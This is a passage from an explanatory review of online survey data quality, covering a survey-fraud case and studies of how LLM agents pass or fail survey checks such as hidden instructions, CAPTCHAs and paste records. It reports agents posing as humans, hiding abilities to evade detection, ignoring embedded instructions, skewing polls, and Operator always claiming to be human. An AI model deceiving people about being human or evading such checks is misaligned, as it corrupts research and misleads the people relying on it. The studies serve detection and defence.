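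Hauser and colleagues tested the list on 900 participants, about 300 from each of three groups. Workers in the standard group needed only the usual approval rating and at least 100 completed tasks, so the group could include approved workers, blocked workers and workers the company had not yet vetted.

| Measure | Approved | Standard | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions answered correctly, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
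| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Offered more than $20 for a soda | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |

The attention checks used impossible statements, such as "I work 28 hours in a typical workday". Blocked workers passed three quarters of them on average, so these checks alone would have been a poor way to find bad respondents. The soda question separated the groups much better. The highest offer was $780,000. Whether the soda came from a resort or a grocery store did not significantly affect blocked workers' offers, while it affected approved workers' offers the most.

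This is good evidence that a record built from many studies predicts data quality better than approval ratings do. However, some of the researchers work for CloudResearch, which had vetted the workers with similar questions, and this gives the list an advantage in the test. A wrongly blocked worker also loses access to many surveys, not just the payment for one. And because the list only covers an account's past behavior, someone else may now be using the account, or the same person may have started answering with help.

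### When the supplier cheats

Vetted lists protect researchers only if the company that supplies the participants is honest. In April 2025, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against eight people over fabricated data from two market research companies, Op4G and Slice (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*).

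The clearest account of the scheme is Ryan Stoudt's *Plea Agreement* (U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire, 2025). Stoudt, a former sales executive at Op4G who became Slice's chief revenue officer, accepted that the government could prove the following facts. From about 2014, senior staff recruited employees, relatives and friends to take surveys while posing as real participants. The staff called these recruits "ants", paid them for each survey and gave them separate links so that they could take the same survey many times. The staff sometimes mixed the fabricated answers with real ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs".

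Clients used some of the usual defences, such as asking screening questions and throwing out surveys that people finished too quickly or took repeatedly from one network address. But the conspirators told the ants how to answer the screening questions, how long to stay on each survey and how to hide their addresses. In an email from March 2020, Stoudt described a survey for adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis who were taking a particular type of medication. It would take only two or three minutes and had no open-ended questions, so clients would have had no written answers to examine.

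According to the plea agreement, the two companies billed clients more than $10 million for work that included fabricated data, and such work helped generate about 90% of their revenue over the last six years. One project could contain both real and fabricated responses, so the 90% figure does not measure the share of answers that were fake.

Four of the eight defendants have pleaded guilty. *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, reported pleas from Frank Hayden, Daniel Harriman and Stoudt in February and March 2026, with sentencing set for May and June. Frank Nappo, another senior leader, pleaded guilty later, according to WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme*. That article put the number of alleged victims at 64 or more, including Google and several universities. No sentences appear to have been reported. The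 indictment's claims about the other four defendants are only allegations.

A whistleblower, Kristen Tripphahn, exposed the scheme after quality checks had failed to do so. She joined Op4G as chief operating officer in 2022 and discovered the fraud about six months later, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026). A labelling vendor could deceive a developer who relies on the vendor's own reports about its workers in the same way, since the vendor can change the records along with the answers.

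Clients still cannot tell which of their data is real. In June 2026, a journal retracted a study of young adults with cancer because the researchers had lost confidence in its results, although they could not show that any of their data was fake. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, hired Op4G in 2020 for a study of mindfulness. An FBI agent said there was no way to know how much of that data was tainted, so Victorson's team discarded all of it and collected it again. The numbers changed slightly and the main findings held. A second sample from another supplier might therefore not have revealed a problem with the first.

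## Tests of survey checks against language models

The checks researchers used before chatbots mostly caught people who were careless or in a hurry, and a program that answers with a language model is neither. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such a program to find out how many checks it could pass. In each trial, the program answered as a different invented American, with a random age, education, income, home state and political party. Most of the tests used o4-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI.

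### Attention checks

Westwood gave the program 20 attention checks from published research, 300 times each. Each required the program to follow an instruction, show that it had understood a passage, solve a logic puzzle or promise to pay attention. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and never failed the logic puzzle. It also answered "no" every time to questions about absurd claims, such as having visited the moon. On another question, where the instructions were for people to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the program always typed 17.

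Much smaller models can pass such checks too. Panda and colleagues ran three open models on a single graphics card and had them take a test survey 600 times in all. The models passed the attention checks in every run they completed. One of the checks used images, which these models cannot process, so they apparently got the answer from the page's code.

Nearly all participants can pass an attention check if they try, so a failure suggests that they didn't try. A model needs no effort to read. Suppose that models supply 10% of a survey's responses and pass 99.8% of the time, while people pass 90% of the time. If the researcher keeps only the responses that pass, the models' share rises to 11%, so the check makes the sample slightly worse.

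Such questions may still catch people who use a chatbot for only part of a survey. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 participants from Prolific and Mechanical Turk about drones and privacy. Among those they suspected of using a chatbot, 67% passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. The leading chatbots all answered it correctly, so the suspects who failed it may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest. But 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly all the other participants came from Prolific, so the gap may reflect differences between the platforms more than chatbot use.

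### Questions that a person should fail

Some researchers use a "reverse shibboleth", a question that hardly anyone can answer, on the theory that only a model would succeed. Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025), in *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, put three such questions to Operator, an OpenAI agent that could use a web browser. Over 100 runs of the survey, Operator answered two of the questions correctly every time. The third asked for a short program in Fortran, an old programming language, and Operator got it right in 97 runs.

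Westwood's program declined 97.7% of such tasks. It never wrote Fortran code or recited the Constitution, and it declined a calculus problem 88% of the time. The results probably differed because Westwood had told the program to imitate human limits, whereas Martherus and colleagues had not told Operator to pretend to be human. A check for excess competence works only if the respondent shows what it can do, and a model can avoid detection by claiming, as most people would, that it can't write Fortran.

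However, Westwood revised the program's instructions until it handled this kind of question acceptably, then left them unchanged for the other tests. The 97.7% therefore shows how the check performs against a respondent whose operator has prepared for it, not how it performs when the questions are unfamiliar.

Consistently hiding knowledge seems harder than declining a task. The program named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for the public. It got 95.5% right when posing as people with postgraduate degrees and 30.0% when posing as people who hadn't finished high school. A researcher could notice that a sample's average score is too high, but this wouldn't identify which respondents were programs.

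Martherus and colleagues had no human participants, so they could not measure false positives. A check that assumes people don't know Fortran could wrongly flag the few who do. Westwood also warns that more complex tasks could exclude people with less education or non-native speakers.

A check can instead use a task that is easy for people and hard for models. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) describes a number that people can pick out from its background because it moves. In a survey, 99.5% of people read the number correctly, a false-positive rate of only 0.5%, while none of the advanced models tested could read it from a GIF or short video. But newer models may be able to read the number, and a participant could read it and then use a chatbot to answer the other questions.

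### Altering a poll

Programs that pass the checks can do more damage than careless people, because their errors can all skew the results in the same direction. Without instructions, 86.3% of the people invented by Westwood's program named China as America's main military rival, compared with 11.7% when Westwood told it to avoid anything negative about China. On the 2028 presidential election, the Republican share was 38.3% without instructions, 97.3% with instructions to favour Republicans and 1% with instructions to favour Democrats. The invented people's stated party hardly changed, so a check of the sample's political balance would not have revealed the bias.

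Westwood also calculated how many such respondents could have changed the apparent leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 participants, and between 10 and 52 added respondents would have been enough. The numbers are small because the race was close. If a candidate leads by a share $m$ in a poll of $n$ people, about $nm$ extra answers for the opponent cancel the lead, so a lead of two percentage points among 1,599 people takes 32 answers to cancel. These figures come from arithmetic, not from a test on a real panel, where an attacker would also need accounts and invitations to the right polls. Westwood thinks polls that recruit from random phone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune.

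A program can also distort results without being instructed to. Westwood repeated an experiment on whether support for a US military strike depends on the target being a democracy. In an earlier study, 50% of people supported a strike on a non-democracy and 41% a strike on a democracy. The program's figures were 57% and 23%, so the difference was 34 points instead of 9. The program had also guessed the hypothesis in more than 84% of trials. It made the effect look larger, whereas the suspect respondents on Mechanical Turk in 2018 had made effects look smaller.

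To save time, Westwood generated the answers for these tests without having the program enter them into survey pages. The results therefore provide little evidence about checks that record how a respondent uses the page.

### Hidden instructions and CAPTCHAs

A hidden instruction is text in a page's code that a program can read but a person cannot see on the screen. It might ask for an odd word, which the researcher then looks for in the answers. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, describe a Prolific study that combined this trick with three other checks, two of which were versions of Google's reCAPTCHA. Version 2 shows a box to tick and sometimes a picture puzzle. Version 3 shows nothing and uses the visitor's behaviour and past activity to calculate a score from 0 (probably a program) to 1 (probably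 a person).

| Check | Participants flagged |
|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2, shown twice | 0.2% |
| reCAPTCHA v3, score below 0.7 | 2.7% |
| Hidden instruction to mention hazelnut | 1.6% |
| Attempt to copy or paste, which the survey blocked | 4.7% |

Detection rates can't be calculated from these figures because nobody knows which participants used a model, but the figures do set an upper limit on false positives. If at least 90% of participants were honest, a check that flagged 1.6% of everyone wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of the honest ones. The checks rarely flagged the same people. Of the 16 people caught by the hidden instruction, only two had low reCAPTCHA scores. The checks also missed cases, since several participants who passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers.

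Tests with known programs show more clearly what such checks miss. In the experiment by Martherus and colleagues, hidden questions, hidden instructions and reCAPTCHA version 3 never caught Operator, and reCAPTCHA version 2 stopped it only some of the time.

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents each take the same survey 40 times. Three were open models running on a desktop computer with free software, two were commercial models running with the same software, and four were complete commercial products. The researchers told every agent to stay in character, to ignore suspicious embedded instructions and never to paste text. For each group, the table shows the lowest and highest percentage of runs in which each check caught an agent.

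| Check | Open models (3) | Commercial models, free software (2) | Commercial products (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3, score of 0.5 or less | 8–30 | 0 | 0–100 |
| Invisible box that only a program could tick | 50–70 | 80–95 | 3–100 |
| Most effective hidden instruction | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Five other hidden instructions | 0 | 0 | 0–3 |
| Attempt to paste | 0 | 0 | 0–100 |
| Picture that resembles a famous illusion | 8–43 | 0–23 | 0–25 |
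| Question about AI use | 0 | 0–40 | 0–8 |

One hidden instruction caught all five agents that only read the page's code, but none of the four that could also see the page as an image. Five similar instructions caught almost nothing. A researcher can't know in advance which version will work, or which agent a participant will use. The invisible box caught every agent at least once, but it caught one of them in only one of 40 runs.

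Every agent failed at least one check, so combining checks would catch more of them, but it would also wrongly flag more people. The failure rates here are only for agents. Rilla and colleagues (2025) point out that a browser's reading mode can reveal hidden text to an honest participant.

### Pasting, typing and mouse records

Operator pasted its written answers even when Martherus and colleagues told it to type. Two of the nine agents in the 2026 tests also tried to paste in every run, against instructions, while the other seven never did. Checking for pasting therefore detects some agents reliably but misses others entirely.

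A single paste is weak evidence that someone used a chatbot, although pasting is the obvious way to enter a chatbot's answer. In Xu and Malkin's main analysis, 31% of participants copied or pasted something at least once. The researchers suspected AI use only if a participant copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They had no independent evidence of who had used a chatbot.

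Other traces were weaker. A rule based on how often participants left the survey's tab matched Xu and Malkin's classification 80% of the time, but a rule that flagged nobody would have matched it 77% of the time, because that share of participants were not suspects. Suspects clicked the mouse about as often as everyone else. They also finished no faster, so a minimum completion time would not have caught them.

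In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher and colleagues (2026) compared the number of keys participants pressed with the length of their answers. A person who submits 400 characters after pressing 20 keys cannot have typed them all. They used this comparison in three Prolific studies with 928 participants and checked each flagged case by hand. About 9% of participants submitted answers consistent with help from a chatbot or another outside source, despite measures to deter it.

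Those participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher on the tasks, gave less consistent answers to questionnaires and were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant. This makes it unlikely that most of them were honest people who wrote their answers in another program and pasted them in. Some may have been, because honest pasting leaves the same record as cheating. Asher and colleagues' simulations suggest that this much undetected cheating can make effects look 10% smaller and increase the sample a study needs by up to 30%.

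Counting keystrokes does not detect people who retype a chatbot's answer. Xu and Malkin doubt that many people do this, since it saves no time on a short survey. The count also cannot detect chatbot use in bounded responses such as ratings, because a rating takes one click whether a person or a chatbot chose it.

The evidence on mouse movements and response times is thinner. WULab's *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, a university guide for researchers, reports that an agent's pointer jumps straight from one target to the next, but gives no error rates. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* concerns a Prolific dataset in which researchers suspected bots because of patterns in the response times. They later accepted another researcher's argument that these patterns were not enough to show that bots were present.

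### Answers that are too typical

Even a model that passes every question with a right answer can be detected by its answers to questions without one. More than 80% of the ZIP codes Operator gave were one of three famous ones in Los Angeles and New York. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspects, 16 chose a scientist, such as Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants. The difference between the two platforms may again explain part of the gap, but there is no obvious reason it would lead so many participants to choose scientists like Turing.

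In their 2026 tests, Rilla and colleagues concluded that written answers distinguished agents from people better than behaviour or ratings did. They measured the distance between an agent's average and the average of 3,242 people:

$$D^2=\sum_j\left(\frac{h_j-a_j}{s_j}\right)^2.$$

Here $h_j$ and $a_j$ are the human and agent averages for the $j$th number that describes an answer, and $s_j$ is that number's standard deviation. A rating is a single number, so the sum has only one term. For text, a small language model turned each answer into 1,024 numbers. The median text distance was 21.1 for the open models and 16.0 for the commercial products.

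These distances are not comparable with the ones for ratings, because $D$ grows with the number of dimensions. A difference of half a standard deviation gives a distance of 0.5 for a rating, but 16 for text if it occurs in all 1,024 dimensions. With only 40 runs per agent, chance alone would give a distance of about 5 for text. The agents' writing differed from people's by more than chance, even though the researchers had told them to write like people. It remains unclear whether text is a better check than behaviour, because a distance between averages is not an error rate for individual participants.

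### Asking people not to use a chatbot

Researchers can also try to discourage chatbot use instead of detecting it. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* cites an experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) in which explicitly asking participants not to use chatbots, and explaining why, reduced use from 10.9% to 7.1%. Disabling paste or showing the source text as an image also reduced use, and doing both nearly halved it. WULab's guide quotes another Prolific figure, a reduction of more than 60%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Participants in the Veselovsky experiment had to summarise a text, which may tempt people to use a chatbot more than an opinion question would.

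Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to agree to complete the survey without AI. None of them met the criteria for suspicion, compared with four of the 50 who received no such request. The difference is not statistically significant, and zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. Doubling the survey's length and pay did not increase suspected AI use.

Xu and Malkin blocked pasting in a survey on Mechanical Turk. They suspected at least 27% of participants of using a chatbot, compared with 84% when pasting was possible, but they had to use different criteria because most of the usual evidence came from pasting. Data quality was still poor, with 29% of participants giving irrelevant answers or just writing "yes" or "no" to open questions. Fourteen percent sent no keystroke data, probably because they had altered or disabled the survey's script.

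Requests can also stop an agent, at least if its developer has trained it to respect them. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three commercial browser agents 30 times each on every version of the survey. Google's Gemini always refused. Claude completed the ordinary survey 17 times and never completed the version that asked for human answers. Perplexity's agent completed the ordinary survey 21 times and the other version 7 times. When they finished a survey, Claude and Perplexity nearly always reported using AI. Operator always claimed to be human. The agents that Rilla and colleagues had told to play a person also rarely admitted using AI, so asking about AI use is a weak defence against anyone who has prepared for the question.

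None of these studies tested whether better pay or a bonus reduces chatbot use. A planned trial listed on the AEA RCT Registry (2026), a public register of economics experiments, would vary both among about 3,000 participants. A second experiment on the registry, *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, varies the instructions about AI before a writing task. Neither appears to have published results. The pay trial would ask participants whether they used AI, which may miss much of the effect. In Xu and Malkin's study, none of the 150 Prolific participants admitted using it, although five met the other criteria for suspicion.

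Penalties are also weak. Prolific tells researchers that failing one of its recommended checks is not in itself grounds for rejecting a participant, so someone who fails may still be paid. Programs are cheap to run. Westwood put the cost at about 5 cents for a survey that pays $1.50, and in the 2026 agent tests the cost ranged from the price of electricity to $1.81.

### What the checks observe

Researchers still rely on methods that these tests have discredited. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data from online workers. Among those who had taken precautions and still found chatbot answers, 61% had used attention checks and 19% had used CAPTCHAs.

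Prolific says that four popular methods do not work against AI-assisted responses: standard attention checks, hidden white text, CAPTCHAs, and researchers' own checks of typing speed or window switching. The evidence on attention checks supports this. For hidden text, Prolific cites a paper from 2020, before ChatGPT. Prolific's warning that hidden text can catch people who use dark mode or assistive technology is more persuasive. WULab still recommends both hidden text and CAPTCHAs. Prolific has a commercial interest because it sells access to participants and recommends its own authenticity checks, which are free to researchers and use some of the same typing and window signals.

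Survey checks can examine the answer, how it was entered, or the person behind the account. The table groups the main checks into these three types and shows which have been tested against a respondent that knew about them.

| What it observes | Check | Test against a respondent that knew of it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Attention check | None needed, since models pass without preparation |
| Answer | Question that a person should fail | Westwood's program declined 97.7% of the tasks |
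| Answer | Hidden instruction | The most effective one caught five of nine warned agents |
| Answer | Unusual writing | Agents told to write like people still differed on average |
| Process | Record of pasting | Two of nine agents pasted although told not to |
| Process | Keystroke record | Participants knew of the recording but had little reason to avoid it |
| Person | Network address and device | None with an agent that tried to hide them |
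| Person | Identity and account history | None |

The entry for keystrokes comes from Xu and Malkin's study. The consent form told participants that the study would record typing, clicks and mouse movements, and most of those on Mechanical Turk pasted text anyway. But Xu and Malkin paid everyone, even those they suspected. If researchers withheld pay based on keystrokes, participants would have a reason to retype the text or find a tool that imitates typing.

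Checks on the person have been tested on the cases that are easiest to detect. Martherus and colleagues could recognise Operator's sessions because they all came from a narrow range of data-centre addresses and had nearly identical device settings. An open model running on a participant's own computer would normally use that person's home connection instead of a data-centre address.

None of these experiments required a program to open a panel account and keep it. Sources disagree about how many programs manage this. Retraction Watch reported on a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of responses from 12 suppliers and about 16% from a thirteenth, while Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that CloudResearch has detected autonomous agents on its platforms. Identity checks could make it harder to run many accounts at once, but Westwood points out that they can confirm that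 a real person started a survey without showing that the same person answered it.

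## How often survey workers use AI

A program that can pass every check is a threat only if people use it. Until 2026, nearly every estimate of how many people use one came from participants' own reports or from detectors with uncertain error rates. AI-assisted responses and automated respondents also need separate estimates.

### Donated chat histories

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, counted AI-assisted responses more directly, by checking what workers had asked ChatGPT while taking surveys. They already had ChatGPT histories that 767 Prolific workers had donated to an unrelated study. In the summer of 2026 they asked these workers for their Prolific records, which give the start and finish time of every submission, and 425 sent them. The 408 workers with usable records had all reported using ChatGPT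 at least once a week. Between December 2022 and February 2026 they made 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies.

In 12,564 of these submissions (1.76%), the worker sent ChatGPT at least one message before finishing. Some messages had nothing to do with the survey, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to review them all. A submission counted as assisted if ChatGPT supplied at least part of what the participant was supposed to provide. This included help that the study allowed, but not polishing of a participant's own answer. Luna classified 7,100 submissions as assisted, or 1.00% of the total (95% confidence interval: 0.72% to 1.32%). The researchers detected no rise in this rate over more than three years.

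Luna's labels matched the lead author's on 88 of the 100 submissions that both classified, so some labels are wrong. But even if every message sent during a survey had been a request for help, the rate would be only 1.76%.

Workers mostly seem to have asked ChatGPT about particular survey questions. In 40% of assisted submissions they had a single exchange with it, and in the rest, the median gap between the first and last message was 29% of the time spent on the survey.

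The biggest gap in the evidence is that Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, and 76.5% of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. If workers asked those services for help as often as they asked ChatGPT, the true rate would be about 2%. For the rate to reach 10%, they would have to ask the other services nine times as often as ChatGPT. The gap also weakens the finding of no growth, since some workers may have switched to another chatbot. On the other hand, weekly ChatGPT users probably get more help than the third or so of Prolific workers who use it less often or never. The histories don't show whether workers submitted what ChatGPT wrote.

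### Many occasional users and a few heavy ones

Of the 408 workers, 21 (5%) made 64.1% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the share of submissions that were assisted falls from 1.00% to 0.40%. These figures imply that the 21 made about 82,000 submissions and used ChatGPT for roughly 5.5% of them.

Most of the workers (68.4%) had used ChatGPT at least once, but only 13.5% had used it for 2% or more of their submissions.

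People report much less use than this. Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers who were not selected for using ChatGPT. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. The rest took part in a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list are true of them. Some lists included the statement about AI, and others were the same except for leaving it out. The difference between the average counts estimates the share of people who have used AI without requiring anyone to admit it. This method gave 14.2%, which is not significantly higher.

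If the donors are typical of weekly ChatGPT users, who made up about 63% of the survey sample, at least 43% of that sample should have used AI on a study at some point. The donors may have been more experienced, and a single wrong label from Luna could cause a non-user to be counted as a user. Still, the gap is large, and the list experiment suggests that fear of getting caught explains little of it. Many workers may have forgotten asking ChatGPT a single question two years earlier.

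Workers who secretly rely on ChatGPT may be less willing to donate their chat histories. Among the donors, the 425 who also sent their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as the 342 who didn't. But more than 2,000 other eligible workers never donated a chat history, so there is no similar comparison for them. If heavy users were twice as common on Prolific as among the donors, the overall rate would be about 1.5%.

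### Researchers almost always pay

Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment and 99.7% of the others. The approval rate was about the same for bounded responses and free text.

Researchers approved these submissions even when they had forbidden AI. Luna flagged 73 assisted submissions in which the worker's messages to ChatGPT included such a ban, and Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 61 of them by hand. One worker withdrew, and researchers paid for the other 60. With no rejections among those 60, the true rejection rate could still be nearly 5%, but even that would be a weak deterrent. The researchers who approved the submissions probably didn't notice the AI help, so their approval doesn't mean they would have accepted it.

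Denison (2025), in *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research*, explains that each rejection lowers a participant's quality score, and that participants whose scores fall too far lose access to studies. Prolific calls this a "powerful deterrent", but it works only if researchers reject submissions. The 21 heaviest users averaged about 217 assisted submissions each. At a rejection rate of 0.4%, each could expect about one rejection in three years for those submissions.

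Prolific may now penalise AI use more effectively. It introduced its check for AI-written answers in May 2025, about three quarters of the way through the period that Sehgal and colleagues studied. Denison writes that staff investigate people who repeatedly fail the check, even if researchers pay them. But the check covers only free text, and in at least 42% of assisted submissions, ChatGPT helped only with answers that weren't free text.

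AI use was more common in longer and better-paid studies. Better-paid studies may ask harder questions, so this doesn't show that higher pay encourages AI use, but it also doesn't support the idea that generous pay alone prevents it.

### Counting automated respondents

In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked for programs that complete whole surveys. They recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms and looked for signs that software was operating the browser, using a check developed by Prolific. According to Retraction Watch, the check flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses in 12 samples and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The paper's abstract gives a range of 11% to 16% for Mechanical Turk.

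Gordon and colleagues think they mostly found old-fashioned scripted bots, because the flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, unlike those of AI agents. This is a reasonable reading of the flagged responses, but the check could have missed more capable programs among the others.

Before the study, Prolific tested the check on 125 surveys completed by AI agents and 124 completed by people, and the check classified all 249 correctly (Gordon, 2026, *Authenticity checks*). Five agents each took the survey 25 times. Four were commercial products, and Prolific's engineers had built the fifth to avoid detection. The human participants were Prolific workers with the highest approval ratings.

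Even with no false positives among 124 people, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.4%. The low flag rate in the larger study is better evidence that false positives are rare. The 125 correct results are weaker evidence of sensitivity than they may seem, because running the same agent 25 times is close to repeating one test 25 times. A sixth agent, or the same agent with different instructions, could behave differently.

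Prolific funded the study. Two of its seven authors, including Gordon, work for the company, and a third used to advise it. The academic authors told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them for their contributions. The study also concluded that platforms with their own panels, such as Prolific, provide the best data and value. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate. He objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that nobody can verify the claims, because the company hasn't made the check available to external researchers.

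Researchers can switch the check on in their Prolific studies, but they can't inspect its rules. Prolific says publishing them would help people evade the check. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, observes more generally that nobody has independently validated the platforms' defences against determined opponents.

Prolific also offers to refund twice the cost of any automated response, but it accepts only its own check as proof (*What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*). Researchers get no refund for automated responses that the check misses, so the guarantee is not evidence that such responses are rare.

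### A test by university researchers

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) used 12 AI detection tests that other researchers can examine. The team gave the tests to AI agents and to 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. Five tests caught many agents but hardly any people: a record of typing, a set of questions that people should be unable to answer, two hidden instructions and reCAPTCHA. The team then ran the survey on seven platforms. The table shows the percentage of respondents who failed.

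| Group | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| People watched in person | 211 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5 | 14.3 |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0 | 41.0 |

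The last column probably overstates the number of automated respondents. Every agent working without human help failed the typing test, except one whose designer knew all the tests in advance. If the agents on Prolific failed it too, they made up at most 1.5% of that sample, or three respondents. Most of the other failures there more likely came from people who looked something up or failed a test by accident. The Prolific result would then be close to that of Gordon and colleagues.

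The results for other platforms are harder to reconcile. Gordon and colleagues found rates of 1% or less everywhere outside Mechanical Turk, but between 3.8% and 11.8% of respondents on five other platforms failed the typing test. Some who failed may have pasted a chatbot's answers, which Prolific's check for automated browsers isn't meant to detect. Gordon and colleagues also recruited people with high approval ratings, which may have lowered their rates. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had small samples, so the exact ranking of the platforms is uncertain, but Mechanical Turk was clearly the worst. It stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

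The agent whose designer knew the tests tried to evade four of them, and none ever caught it. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, are not much reassured by this, because the cost of running agents has been falling fast. They also point out that operators can learn from each published set of tests which behaviour to hide.

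### The dispute over the threat

Westwood had shown that a program could pass nearly all the usual checks. In a 2026 letter, Westwood and Samuel Frederick argued that contamination was already "real and substantial". They audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI. Sehgal and colleagues cite the letter's projection that AI assistance in 4.4% of responses would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. That would require the assisted answers to differ from the others by about 52 points. At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues found, the same difference would move the result by only about half a point.

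Half a point can still matter in a close election. One percent of the average poll Westwood examined is 16 people, enough to change the apparent leader in the closest polls if all 16 favour the same candidate. That is unlikely if unconnected people are using chatbots to save effort, but quite possible if somebody is trying to manipulate the poll.

The best argument for Westwood's position is that a low count does not rule out programs that went undetected. A program good enough to pass a researcher's checks may also pass those in a prevalence study, as the agent whose designer knew the tests did. The platforms have the best evidence about their own participants, but also a commercial reason to report that those participants are human.

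Rothschild and colleagues reply that completing a single survey is much easier than maintaining an account on a managed panel without attracting suspicion. Denison describes some of the obstacles on Prolific. New participants must match a live video of their face to a government identity document, and they may later be told without warning to repeat the video check within an hour. They can take only one study at a time, so a program using one account earns no more than a person would.

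These obstacles make it hard for one operator to run hundreds of accounts. They do less to stop a real account holder who passes the video check and then lets a program answer the surveys. That person earns the same pay for less work, so the incentive remains despite Denison's argument about earnings.

Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld his code and that Westwood and Frederick published neither their questionnaire nor their sampling and analysis methods. They add that they see no sign in the letter of the usual measures against AI assistance, so the rate it reports is probably higher than a typical researcher would see. The objection about disclosure is fair, but it applies equally to Prolific's secret check.

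A similar argument took place over behavioural experiments. One group of researchers suspected bots because of response times in their Prolific data. Chetverikov (2026) replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, and the group conceded the point. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* reports that they then made videos of bots they had built through prompting alone performing three typical experiments. Here too, researchers have shown that bots can do the task, but they haven't shown that many are doing it.

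The evidence on current AI use favours Rothschild and colleagues, at least for Prolific. It gives much less reason to trust that platforms would notice a rise. Nobody outside a platform has published a test in which a program tried to keep an account for months.

### Why estimates run from 0% to 35%

Sehgal and colleagues report that published estimates of AI assistance range from 0% to 35%. The table includes two higher figures, one from Mechanical Turk and one that counted any copying or pasting.

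| Source | Participants and task | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific, all kinds of studies | Submissions in which ChatGPT supplied part of an answer | 1.0% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | General sample of Prolific workers | People who said they had ever used AI on a study | 11.3% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Participants in an online survey | People who said they used AI on open-ended questions | 34% |
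| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, three versions of a survey about drones | People with suspicious copying and pasting | 0%, 2% and 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, same survey | People with suspicious copying and pasting, or who admitted AI use | 84% |
| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific, one page with an open-ended question | People who tried to copy or paste | 45% |

The 34% figure comes from *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025). They apparently asked people about their habits, so it is a share of people, not of answers. If 34% of people used a chatbot on 3% of their surveys, about 1% of submissions would involve one, so the figure is compatible with the donated histories.

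The rate depends as much on the task as on the definition. The 1.00% is an average over everything the workers did on Prolific, including studies that required no writing. About 0.6% of all submissions included a free-text answer that ChatGPT had helped with. If only one study in ten had asked for substantial writing, the rate in those studies would be about 6%, close to the 8% that Xu and Malkin found in the basic version of their drone survey. Workers are even more likely to use chatbots for tasks such as summarising a text.

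Xu and Malkin used the same survey and criteria on both platforms, so their figures show how much the platform matters. The differences among their three Prolific results mean little because each group had only 50 people.

Methods based on traces can also overcount AI use. In an early version of their paper, Rilla and colleagues described "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of submissions. The later version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study tried to copy or paste. Some of them may have been looking up a word or moving their own text, so the rate of AI use in that pilot was probably below 45%.

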